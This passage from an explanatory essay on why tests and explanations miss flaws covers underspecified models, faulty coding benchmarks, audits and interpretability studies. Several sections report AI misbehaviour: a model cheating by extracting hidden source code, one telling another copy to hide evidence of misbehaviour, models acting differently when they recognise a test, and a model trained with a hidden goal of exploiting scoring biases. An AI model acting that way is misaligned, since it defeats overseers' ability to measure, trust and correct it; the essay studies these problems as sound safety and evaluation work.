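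| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The fall in average accuracy shows that all the models were bad at pixelated images, and the last column shows that some were much worse than others. If the results followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images, compared with about half a point on ordinary ones. Picking the model with the highest ordinary score would not have helped, since that score had little or no relation to performance on the altered images. A larger type of model did better, averaging 55.5 per cent on pixelated images, but its results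 still varied several times more on them than on ordinary photographs.

The researchers found a similar effect in a program that detects eye disease in diabetics. Ten versions performed almost equally on the standard test, but varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. There were only 287 of these images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the researchers calculated that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

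Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of a misleading clue in the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious patches. The ink helped predict the diagnosis in that data, so any program trained on the data would probably learn to use it. An underspecified procedure, by contrast, may produce some good models, but the test can't show which ones they are.

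Later research is more encouraging. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of models and found that those with better scores on the standard test usually did better in new conditions too. Both findings can be true, because a standard test may separate good models from bad ones without helping to choose among 50 that have almost the same score. Similarly, taller people weigh more on average, but height can't predict weight among people who are all 175 centimetres tall.

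Miller and colleagues also found weaker relationships in some cases, including certain artificially altered images and a collection of tissue slides. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that models with better standard scores do worse in new conditions. According to *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent.

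The random seed doesn't always matter much. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of language models, ten at each of five sizes. Training went much the same way in most runs, with a few outliers. The largest models had 410 million parameters, so all of them were tiny by current standards.

A standard test can miss large differences in how well models of different designs handle new data. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) trained six models to classify brain scans. On the standard test they scored between 94.5 and 95.6 per cent, with no statistically significant difference between any two, but 36 per cent of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. On 1,675 scans from a separate collection, with duplicates removed, the scores ranged from 77.6 to 95.0 per cent. The lowest score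 came from a model that its developers had first trained on medical images, and a hospital relying on the standard test would have had no reason to avoid that model.

### When the oracle is wrong

An unreliable oracle can spoil a test even if the conditions are right. If the plant's oracle detects only half of all failures, 30,000 clean tests rule out failure rates above 2 in 10,000, rather than 1 in 10,000. If it can't detect a particular type of failure, for example because it checks that the valves close but not that they stay closed, no number of clean tests puts a limit on the rate of that type.

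SWE-bench, a group of benchmarks for AI programming, has had this kind of trouble. Each problem describes a bug or a missing feature in a real program and asks a model to change the code. Hidden tests, which come from the programmers' original solution, check whether the change works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

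OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those 500, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests insisted on details that the description didn't require.
- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
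- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

One problem requires a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix fails if the model gives the function another name. In another problem, the original programmers fixed three bugs at once. The description mentions only one, but the tests check all three.

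OpenAI chose problems that were hard for o3, so the figure of 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems are 16.4 per cent of the 500, and the best models were failing 19.1 per cent. Flawed tests could therefore account for most of the remaining failures.

Some models passed these faulty tests anyway. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the description never mentioned. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the option from the software's release notes. When OpenAI probed three models from different companies, all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problems, which means this material was in their training data. A rising score could therefore reflect memorized answers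 rather than improved programming.

OpenAI advised developers to use another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter picked out 286 for closer inspection. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of those to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

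This audit also found the opposite error, tests so limited that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks. The best reported score on the benchmark was 80.3 per cent, or 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks. With the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, at least 105 were. Simply removing these passes would not correct the score, because a model may have solved some of the broken tasks properly.

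OpenAI has an interest in how people regard these benchmarks, because it sells models that compete on them. But its examples are specific, and other programmers can check them against the public code. The second audit may also have missed faults, since the engineers reviewed only tasks the filter had picked out.

### One test, three results

People may agree about what happened in a test and still disagree about how to score it. METR measures AI systems by their "time horizon", the length of software task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is how long a skilled person takes. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended on how it scored cheating.

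METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same supporting software.

| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
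| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The interval of 5 to 40 hours shows how uncertain the estimate is if cheating counts as failure. It does not account for uncertainty about whether cheating should count as failure, and the other two estimates fall outside it.

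A simpler case shows why more data wouldn't settle this. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, solves it honestly four times, fails honestly twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. With 10,000 attempts in the same proportions, each figure would be accurate to within about 1 percentage point, but the three figures would still be just as far apart.

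The right way to score cheating depends on what someone wants to know. A company that wants working code should count it as failure. But that may underestimate what the model could do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can satisfy the scoring program by any means. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

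Giving each rule a probability and averaging the results would be a mistake, because the three estimates measure different things. The rules also share a weakness, since any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success under all of them.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this largely on evidence from outside the test, namely other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

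### Systems that recognise a test

Tests are not independent if a single factor can affect all their results. For a language model, one such factor might be recognising that it is being tested.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of real prompts. If it behaves the same way in tests, the chance that it gives no harmful answers to 299 prompts is about 5 per cent. Now suppose the test prompts are all in the same style, and there is an even chance that the model detects the whole set as a test and gives only harmless answers. The chance of seeing no harmful answers rises to about 52 per cent. Even if testers added another 100,000 prompts in that style, the chance would not fall below 50 per cent.

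Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked whether each was a test. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

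Li and colleagues found that models judged real conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to be more realistic than real conversations with other models, so scores depend partly on which model's conversations the researchers use. They also measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether models do so unprompted or behave differently as a result.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes two studies. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that models' answers on benchmarks changed little when their reasoning mentioned being tested, while Aranguri and Bloom found that such reasoning made one model refuse more requests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic made its model Claude Sonnet 4.5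 less likely to mention being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) mentions another study in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

When a model recognises a test, the result can be hard to interpret, though it isn't always worthless. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

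A model may also behave worse in a test than in use. Li and colleagues point out that this might happen because the model treats its actions in a simulation as having no consequences. Sometimes they do have consequences. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had got into the systems of real organisations during security evaluations. The specifications of these tests were incomplete, because the people running them had wrongly assumed that the models were isolated from outside systems.

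### Tests that produce surprises

Although the problems described so far count against treating a test result as a complete measurement, people discovered most of them by testing. D'Amour and colleagues found the problem with pixelated images by testing models on them, and OpenAI discovered that models had memorised answers after seeing a test result that was too good. A test can lead people to add to the specification if they notice an odd result and investigate it.

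Some methods are designed to make this more likely. In exploratory testing, a term that the software tester Cem Kaner introduced in the 1980s, testers choose each test based on the last result instead of following a script. Suppose someone testing the plant's shutdown system notices that the valves close slightly more slowly each time. She tries a hundred demands in quick succession, and a motor overheats. A script that left an hour between demands would not have revealed this.

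There is less evidence for exploratory testing, which uses no prepared test cases, than its popularity might suggest. In a 2007 experiment by Juha Itkonen and colleagues, students tested a text editor both with and without prepared cases. They were about equally good at finding faults either way, but reported more faults that didn't exist when they used prepared cases. This is still a reasonable result for exploratory testing, which saves the work of writing the cases.

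Red-teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose, can find failures that ordinary users would rarely cause. If a red team finds three ways to make a model give dangerous advice in a week, those failures exist, but testers still don't know how often users will encounter them. The team didn't draw its prompts from the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs the system receives in normal use. Testers therefore need random tests drawn from that profile to measure how often known failures occur, and less structured tests such as red-teaming to find new ones.

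Engineers can also look for inputs on which equally good models disagree. They can do this without knowing the correct answer or having thought of the condition that causes the failure. When D'Amour and colleagues compared pairs of their 50 classifiers, the two models disagreed on 24.5 per cent of ordinary photographs and 50.9 per cent of ObjectNet photographs of the same kinds of object. A hospital could run several versions of a diagnostic program and have a doctor look at any scan on which they differ. This would not catch an error that every version makes, such as mistaking ink for a sign of cancer.

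Other failures appear only in use. In the late 1950s, many pregnant women took the sedative thalidomide for morning sickness, and thousands of babies were born with severe limb defects. Doctors in Germany and Australia linked the defects to the drug in 1961. Nobody had listed limb defects as something to check for, but they were normally so rare that a few cases stood out. If the drug had made a common problem slightly more common, doctors might have taken much longer to notice.

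Companies can monitor AI systems in a similar way. METR reports that OpenAI monitored how GPT-5.6 Sol was used within the company and found several incidents, including attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents.

Releasing a product in stages limits the harm while people look for such problems. Suppose a fault affects one use in 100,000, and a full release would mean a million uses a day. About ten people would encounter the fault on the first day of a full release. If the company first releases the product to 1 per cent of its users, it can expect about three incidents in 30 days, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. The calculation is the same as for the zero-failure bound, but the aim here is to find the failure.

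Staged release works only if someone recognises an incident and the company can still withdraw the product. The first users also need to resemble later ones. For example, a company that tries out a car only in Phoenix won't learn how it handles snow. Even a small release may be too dangerous if a single failure could be catastrophic.

### Unknown unsafe scenarios

In 2022 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448, a standard for car manufacturers that makes the search for unlisted failures a distinct task. It covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work exactly as designed and still be unable to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor.

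ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car stops at a red light in light rain | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera |
| **Unknown** | The car copes with something nobody considered | The car fails to cope with something nobody considered |

Engineers aim to make both groups of unsafe scenarios, known and unknown, acceptably small. They first try to turn unknown unsafe scenarios into known ones by analysing the design, varying conditions at random in simulations, driving long distances on real roads and monitoring cars after sale. They then deal with the known unsafe scenarios by improving the car or restricting where and when it can drive itself.

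Suppose a test car brakes hard for a picture of a stop sign on an advertisement. Nobody had listed this possibility, but it is now a known unsafe scenario. The engineers change the software to check each stop sign against a map, and the car no longer brakes for the advertisement. But the car may now ignore a temporary stop sign at roadworks, a new unknown unsafe scenario that the repair created.

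The four groups are useful for planning, but nobody can count the scenarios in the bottom row. Even the number of known scenarios depends on how finely the engineers describe them. "A cyclist ahead" may be on the list, and the car may pass every test of it but be confused by a cyclist towing a trailer. The engineers could still say they had covered cyclists, just as Savage's gambler had covered "heads".

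Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a range of questions that people might ask about a self-driving car. Some cover a specific list of scenarios, such as which sensor readings make the car leave the road by 10 centimetres. A broader question is whether the car drives safely in cities, for which there is no complete list of scenarios or safety criteria. ISO 21448 is an attempt to answer the broader question by repeatedly adding scenarios to a specific list.

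### When can testers stop?

No test can prove that a list of failures is complete, so testers usually stop when they no longer find new problems. If a test fleet finds 20 new unsafe scenarios in its first million kilometres and only 2 in its second, a third million will probably reveal few more. Good–Turing estimation makes this reasoning more exact, but it only applies to more driving of the same kind. Similarly, a team that tested a system on a million ordinary photographs without a surprise would still not know how it handles pixelated ones.

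A second team of testers can provide a better check. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing what fraction of the next catch is marked. Testers can estimate the number of faults in a similar way. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 15 are probably about half of all the faults, which makes the total about 30. The two teams found 25 different faults between them, so about 5 remain unfound.

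This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Teams trained in the same way may also miss the same kinds of fault. It makes sense to choose a second team with different experience and methods, and to trust a small estimate less if the teams were alike.

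Testers can also compare the cost of further testing with the harm it is likely to prevent. If the faults found in the past three months would have caused about £500,000 of damage in the first month, £100,000 in the second and £20,000 in the third, and each month of testing costs £50,000, another month may not be worth it. This comparison is reasonable for a program that sorts holiday photographs. For a chemical plant, the harm may come mostly from one rare accident, and the cost of the small faults found so far is almost no guide to that accident.

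The decision to stop testing therefore depends as much on what happens after a missed failure as on how many failures might remain. People can stop testing the photograph program early because they can repair it after a complaint. The plant's engineers can stop sooner if a mechanical relief valve would prevent an explosion even when the software fails in a way nobody foresaw. They should also decide beforehand what would make them resume testing, such as the valves closing late on any demand or a change in the plant's chemicals.

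Finding no new problems is a weaker reason to stop looking if the system might be avoiding detection. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less often in its tests, because the models may have learned to hide their misbehavior. GPT-5.6 Sol already showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR thinks that tests before release cannot establish whether a model has become better behaved or only better at evading monitoring, and that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

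## Does explanation reveal what tests miss?

A person who can see how a system reaches its answers may notice a flaw that no test covers. Doshi-Velez and Kim based their case for explanation on this. A bank can't list every hidden factor that might make its credit scores discriminatory, so it can't test for them all. But its staff know more about fairness than they could write down in advance. If the system can explain its scores, they can check the explanations against what they know and may recognise a problem they would not have thought to list.

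The most modest claim this argument can support is that explanation can expose some gaps that tests miss. The claim that nothing else can expose them is much stronger, and Doshi-Velez and Kim did not make it. A separate claim is that a system is safe once someone has understood it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that claims about explanation needed evidence. They thought the best test of an explanation was whether it helped people do the real job, for example by finding more errors. They also thought researchers should compare it with explanations written by people.

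### The pneumonia model

The best-known case in favour of explanation comes from a medical project in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes how researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an AUROC of 0.86 for telling patients who died from those who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method.

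Another program in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data, but only because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek treatment sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

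Testing the models on new patients could not have revealed this. Suppose that 5 per cent of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 per cent would die without it. The test patients came from the same data as the training patients, so about 5 per cent of those with asthma would have died. A model that predicted a 5 per cent risk for asthma patients would therefore score better than one that predicted 20 per cent, the risk that matters for admission.

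The rule looked suspicious only to someone who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Working out what had gone wrong also required knowing that these patients usually went to intensive care. Neither fact was in the data, which included 46 details about each patient, such as age, temperature and blood test results, but not the treatment.

The researchers concluded that the neural networks had surely also learned that asthma lowered risk. They could have corrected this, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. So they chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them see the coefficient responsible and change it.

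Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used a more accurate kind of readable model to reanalyse data on 14,199 of the patients. The model has 56 graphs, 46 for single facts and 10 for pairs of facts. Each graph gives a score, and the model adds the scores to a baseline risk of about 10 per cent. For example, a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point would raise a patient's risk from 10 to about 23 per cent if all other scores were zero. The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression.

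The graphs showed that the model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Another graph revealed that staff had entered zero for any normal heart rate. Zero was recorded for 91 per cent of patients, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital started entering the true figures, the model would have no training data for most patients' heart rates.

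Explanation can therefore expose a gap that an ordinary test misses, but the same case is evidence that reading a model isn't enough. The 1990s project had readable rules and a readable logistic regression, and its researchers still didn't recognise the problems with lung disease and chest pain. In his slides, Caruana asks what other bad patterns the rules had missed.

Reading a whole model also becomes impractical as models grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with more than 4,000 graphs, to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. They examined its predictions for three patients, looking only at the six graphs that contributed most to each. Reading explanations one patient at a time is a form of sampling, so the zero-failure bound applies. A hospital that read 300 explanations and found nothing wrong still could not rule out problems in up to about 1 per cent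 of cases.

### Catching mistakes one at a time

The pneumonia researchers could study a whole model before anyone used it. More often, a person sees a single prediction and has to decide whether to accept it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people to test whether seeing how a model works helps people make that decision.

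In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of flats in New York. Most had help from a model, which gave them all the same predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about the flat.

Ten of the twelve flats in the main part of the experiment were typical, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of how many a flat of that size would need, so it greatly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

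People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. On typical flats, they were no more likely to follow the model's predictions than people with the hidden eight-fact model, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. For the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula gave estimates closer to the model's mistaken price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results.

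The other unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, so the researchers could compare people's estimates with its actual price. People who saw a formula made less accurate estimates than those who saw only the model's answer, and both groups were less accurate than people who had no model.

The researchers suspected that people overlooked the odd number of bathrooms because the formula gave them too much to look at. In the fourth experiment, they showed some people a note saying that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. People who saw a formula also corrected the model's mistakes better in the third experiment, in which everyone made their own estimates before learning about the model.

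The participants were recruited online, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model. Doctors examining a diagnostic program might do better. But the results count against a common plan for making AI safe, which is to show users the system's reasoning and rely on them to catch its errors. The note about unusual flats worked better than the formula, but someone had to decide what counted as unusual before writing it.

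### Flaws that nobody suspects

Gaps in a specification are hardest to find when nobody suspects them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this problem by training image classifiers with deliberate flaws. One classifier estimated age from hand X-rays. The researchers added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty, so the classifier could use the tag instead of the bones.

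To confirm that the classifier relied on the tag, the researchers took untagged X-rays that it had placed in older groups, added the tag and counted how many moved to the youngest group. They called a classifier flawed if more than 85 per cent moved, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent did. They made other flawed classifiers using a striped pattern or a blurred background instead of the tag.

They then tried three kinds of explanation. Heat maps mark the parts of an image that most affected the answer. Concept scores measure how much an answer depends on an idea the user supplies, such as "striped". The third method ranks the training images by their influence on an answer.

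All three methods are much more useful to someone who already suspects the tag. That person can make a heat map of a tagged image and see whether the tag lights up, or compute a concept score for tags. Someone who has never thought about tags won't compute that score, and may look only at heat maps of untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues found that, on untagged images, the methods could not reliably distinguish a flawed classifier from a normal one. Heat maps also gave false alarms, suggesting that a classifier relied on a planted signal when it didn't.

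The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. They warned some participants about possible misleading signals. None of the explanations was effective at revealing the flaw to participants who weren't warned. Among those who were, the researchers found evidence that only concept scores helped, and only when the signal was easy to see.

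People often cite an earlier, more encouraging experiment to illustrate the benefits of explanation. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed its results to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing which parts of the images it relied on, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

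The two experiments are compatible. Snow is easy to see and obviously not part of a wolf, and nearly half the students had already thought of it. A blurred background is harder to notice, and even an expert might not realise that a model could use it. So explanations seem to be best at revealing flaws that people already half suspect.

As with other tests, finding nothing wrong in an explanation is reassuring only if readers would probably have spotted a flaw. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a system has a serious flaw. Finding nothing reduces that chance to about 2 per cent if readers would notice the flaw 90 per cent of the time, but only to about 15 per cent if they would notice it 30 per cent of the time.

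### Audits of language models

Experts with more time and better access to a system may find more. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to have a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. They gave the model invented documents describing 52 supposed biases in the program that would score its answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit others too, as though its goal was to get high scores in any way it could.

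The teams knew they were looking for something concerning but not what it was. Three of them had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, prompting the model to elicit revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret.

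This is better evidence that access helps than that explanation does. The successful teams could read documents describing the biases the model was exploiting, so the training data may have helped them more than seeing inside the network did. There were also only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the chance that it would be the team with the least access was still one in four.

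*AuditBench* (2026) compares methods on a larger scale, using 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that they don't reveal when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent messages and analysed the replies. Models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than those trained on examples of the behaviour, so the model that Marks and colleagues used may have been a relatively easy case.

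In both studies, someone had planted the flaw, so the auditors could find out whether they were right. An auditor who finds no flaw in an ordinary model can't check that conclusion this way.

### Several explanations for one system

An explanation can also look convincing and be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested so many tiny regions separately that some matched the photographs by chance.

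The paper describes similar results in AI. In one experiment, a simple program classified film reviews as positive or negative using the internal activity of BERT, a language model. It did much better than guessing, but this did not show that BERT had learned to represent opinions. When the experimenters repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random settings, which had learned nothing, the results did not differ significantly from the original ones. The words in a review affect even a random network's activity, and the program could use those differences to classify the reviews.

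Comparing a network with random copies can expose an explanation that would fit anything, but it doesn't help when several incompatible explanations all fit the real network. The paper illustrates this with a tiny system that receives a 0 or a 1 and copies it to two internal parts, A and B. Its output is 1 if either part is 1. The table compares the system with three explanations of how it works.

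| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, with A forced to 1 | Input 0, with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real system | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Only A matters" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Only B matters" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Both matter" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations are correct for every ordinary input, so watching the system run for longer won't tell them apart. Choosing the simplest doesn't help either, since "only A" and "only B" are equally simple. The last two columns show that an experimenter can rule both out by changing A and B directly.

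A mistake here could be dangerous. Suppose the input is whether a patient has asthma, and an output of 1 lowers the patient's predicted risk. An engineer who believed that only A mattered would disable A and think the problem was solved, but the system would still lower asthma patients' predicted risk through B.

In this example it is obvious which changes to try, but in a large network, duplicate routes may operate only in some circumstances, and nobody knows in advance which changes will reveal them. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, rather than choose one. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. This exemption seems right, because if a doubtful heat map leads someone to test for a hospital tag, the test can still find the flaw. But if the same heat map is the reason someone approves a classifier, it needs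 to be correct.

Language models can also give written explanations of their answers, and these have the same weakness. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the answer was always option A. The models often chose A even when it was wrong, and gave a plausible argument for it that didn't mention the pattern. Written reasoning is still a useful source of clues. OpenAI learned from GPT-5.2's reasoning that the model had memorised details from a program's release notes.

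### Finding the gap in other ways

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination, and that there are often other ways to achieve those aims. For example, a bank can look for discrimination without knowing how its program works, by comparing decisions about different groups or by submitting the same application twice with only the applicant's sex changed.

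Direct tests of this kind have found flaws that ordinary tests missed. Adebayo and colleagues mention a program that detected hip fractures partly from the type of scanner used. When Marcus Badgeley and colleagues tested it on patients with and without fractures who were alike in other respects, including how the hospital had handled them, it did no better than guessing.

Even the asthma problem might have been found without a readable model. The rule compared asthma patients with pneumonia patients in general, so a table of death rates for each condition would probably have shown the same surprising result. Someone could also have asked the hospitals how they treated each group. These possibilities, and the surprises that tests produce, are good reasons to reject the claim that only explanation can expose a gap in the problem specification.

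The best reply to Krishnan is that her alternatives require people to decide beforehand what to look for. A bank that compares men with women won't discover that its program penalises people who apply late at night, who may mostly be nurses and other shift workers. An explanation that included the time of day might lead someone to ask why it mattered. In the pneumonia project, people could find the asthma problem by reading the rule, without having suspected it first.

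But an explanation reveals such things only if it presents them in a form people recognise, and the people in Adebayo and colleagues' study often failed to notice flaws they hadn't been told about. Krishnan's argument is therefore strongest when people can say exactly what worries them, since they can usually test for that directly. It is weaker when they can't, although there is little evidence so far that explanation works in those cases either.

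### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required the kind of explanation that people demand from AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They rely on trials showing that these drugs help. London thinks hospitals should treat diagnostic programs the same way, testing each one for a particular use and restricting it to that use. If they choose a less accurate program because they can understand it, the extra mistakes will harm some patients.

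He also points out that convincing explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible because they believed this would stop the disease from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. This is strong evidence against relying on explanation alone.

London reads the pneumonia case differently from Caruana and colleagues. He thinks the asthma rule correctly predicted what happens to patients under normal care, and that the mistake would have been using it to decide who needed that care. Caruana (2022) says much the same in the slides for a later talk, where he calls the original model correct for insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. London concludes that people should work out which questions the data can answer, and he doubts that they need a readable model to do this.

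A trial can miss the problem too. Suppose doctors at a hospital decide whom to admit among 1,000 pneumonia patients, and the unrepaired model decides for another 1,000. Each group includes 50 people with asthma. The doctors' decisions lead to 2 deaths among them, while the model sends them home and 10 die. About 109 patients in each group would normally die of pneumonia, and chance alone would make the two totals differ by 14 or more about a third of the time. The 8 extra deaths could easily go unnoticed, especially if the model made better decisions about other patients.

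The hospital would probably notice the problem if it had planned to count asthma patients separately, but it would need a reason to do so. Reading the model could provide that reason before anybody died. London could accept this and still insist on the trial, because reading the model can't show whether patients would do better if the hospital used it. The reply therefore supports using explanation to decide what a trial should measure, a smaller role than most supporters of readable models have in mind.

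### Systems that may not need explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted part of London's argument before he made it. They held that a system doesn't need to be explained if long use has validated it or if its mistakes do little harm.

Both exemptions depend on the specification. To know that mistakes are harmless, someone needs a fairly complete list of the harms they could cause. Ad servers, one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples, could do more harm than showing an advertisement that nobody wants. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that online searches for names more common among Black Americans were more likely to produce advertisements suggesting that the person had an arrest record. An employer looking up a job applicant might have seen them. Sweeney found the pattern by searching for names, without any explanation from the advertising system, but she couldn't tell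 from her results whether the cause was the advertiser's choices, the system's design or the habits of people who clicked on the advertisements.

Aircraft collision avoidance, another of their examples, must be exempt because it has been validated, since its mistakes can kill hundreds of people. The standard system, TCAS, detects nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. If both aircraft have it, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Large airliners in the United States have had to carry it since the early 1990s.

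In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later, TCAS, the collision avoidance system on both aircraft, told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, the cargo crew followed TCAS, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on both aircraft.

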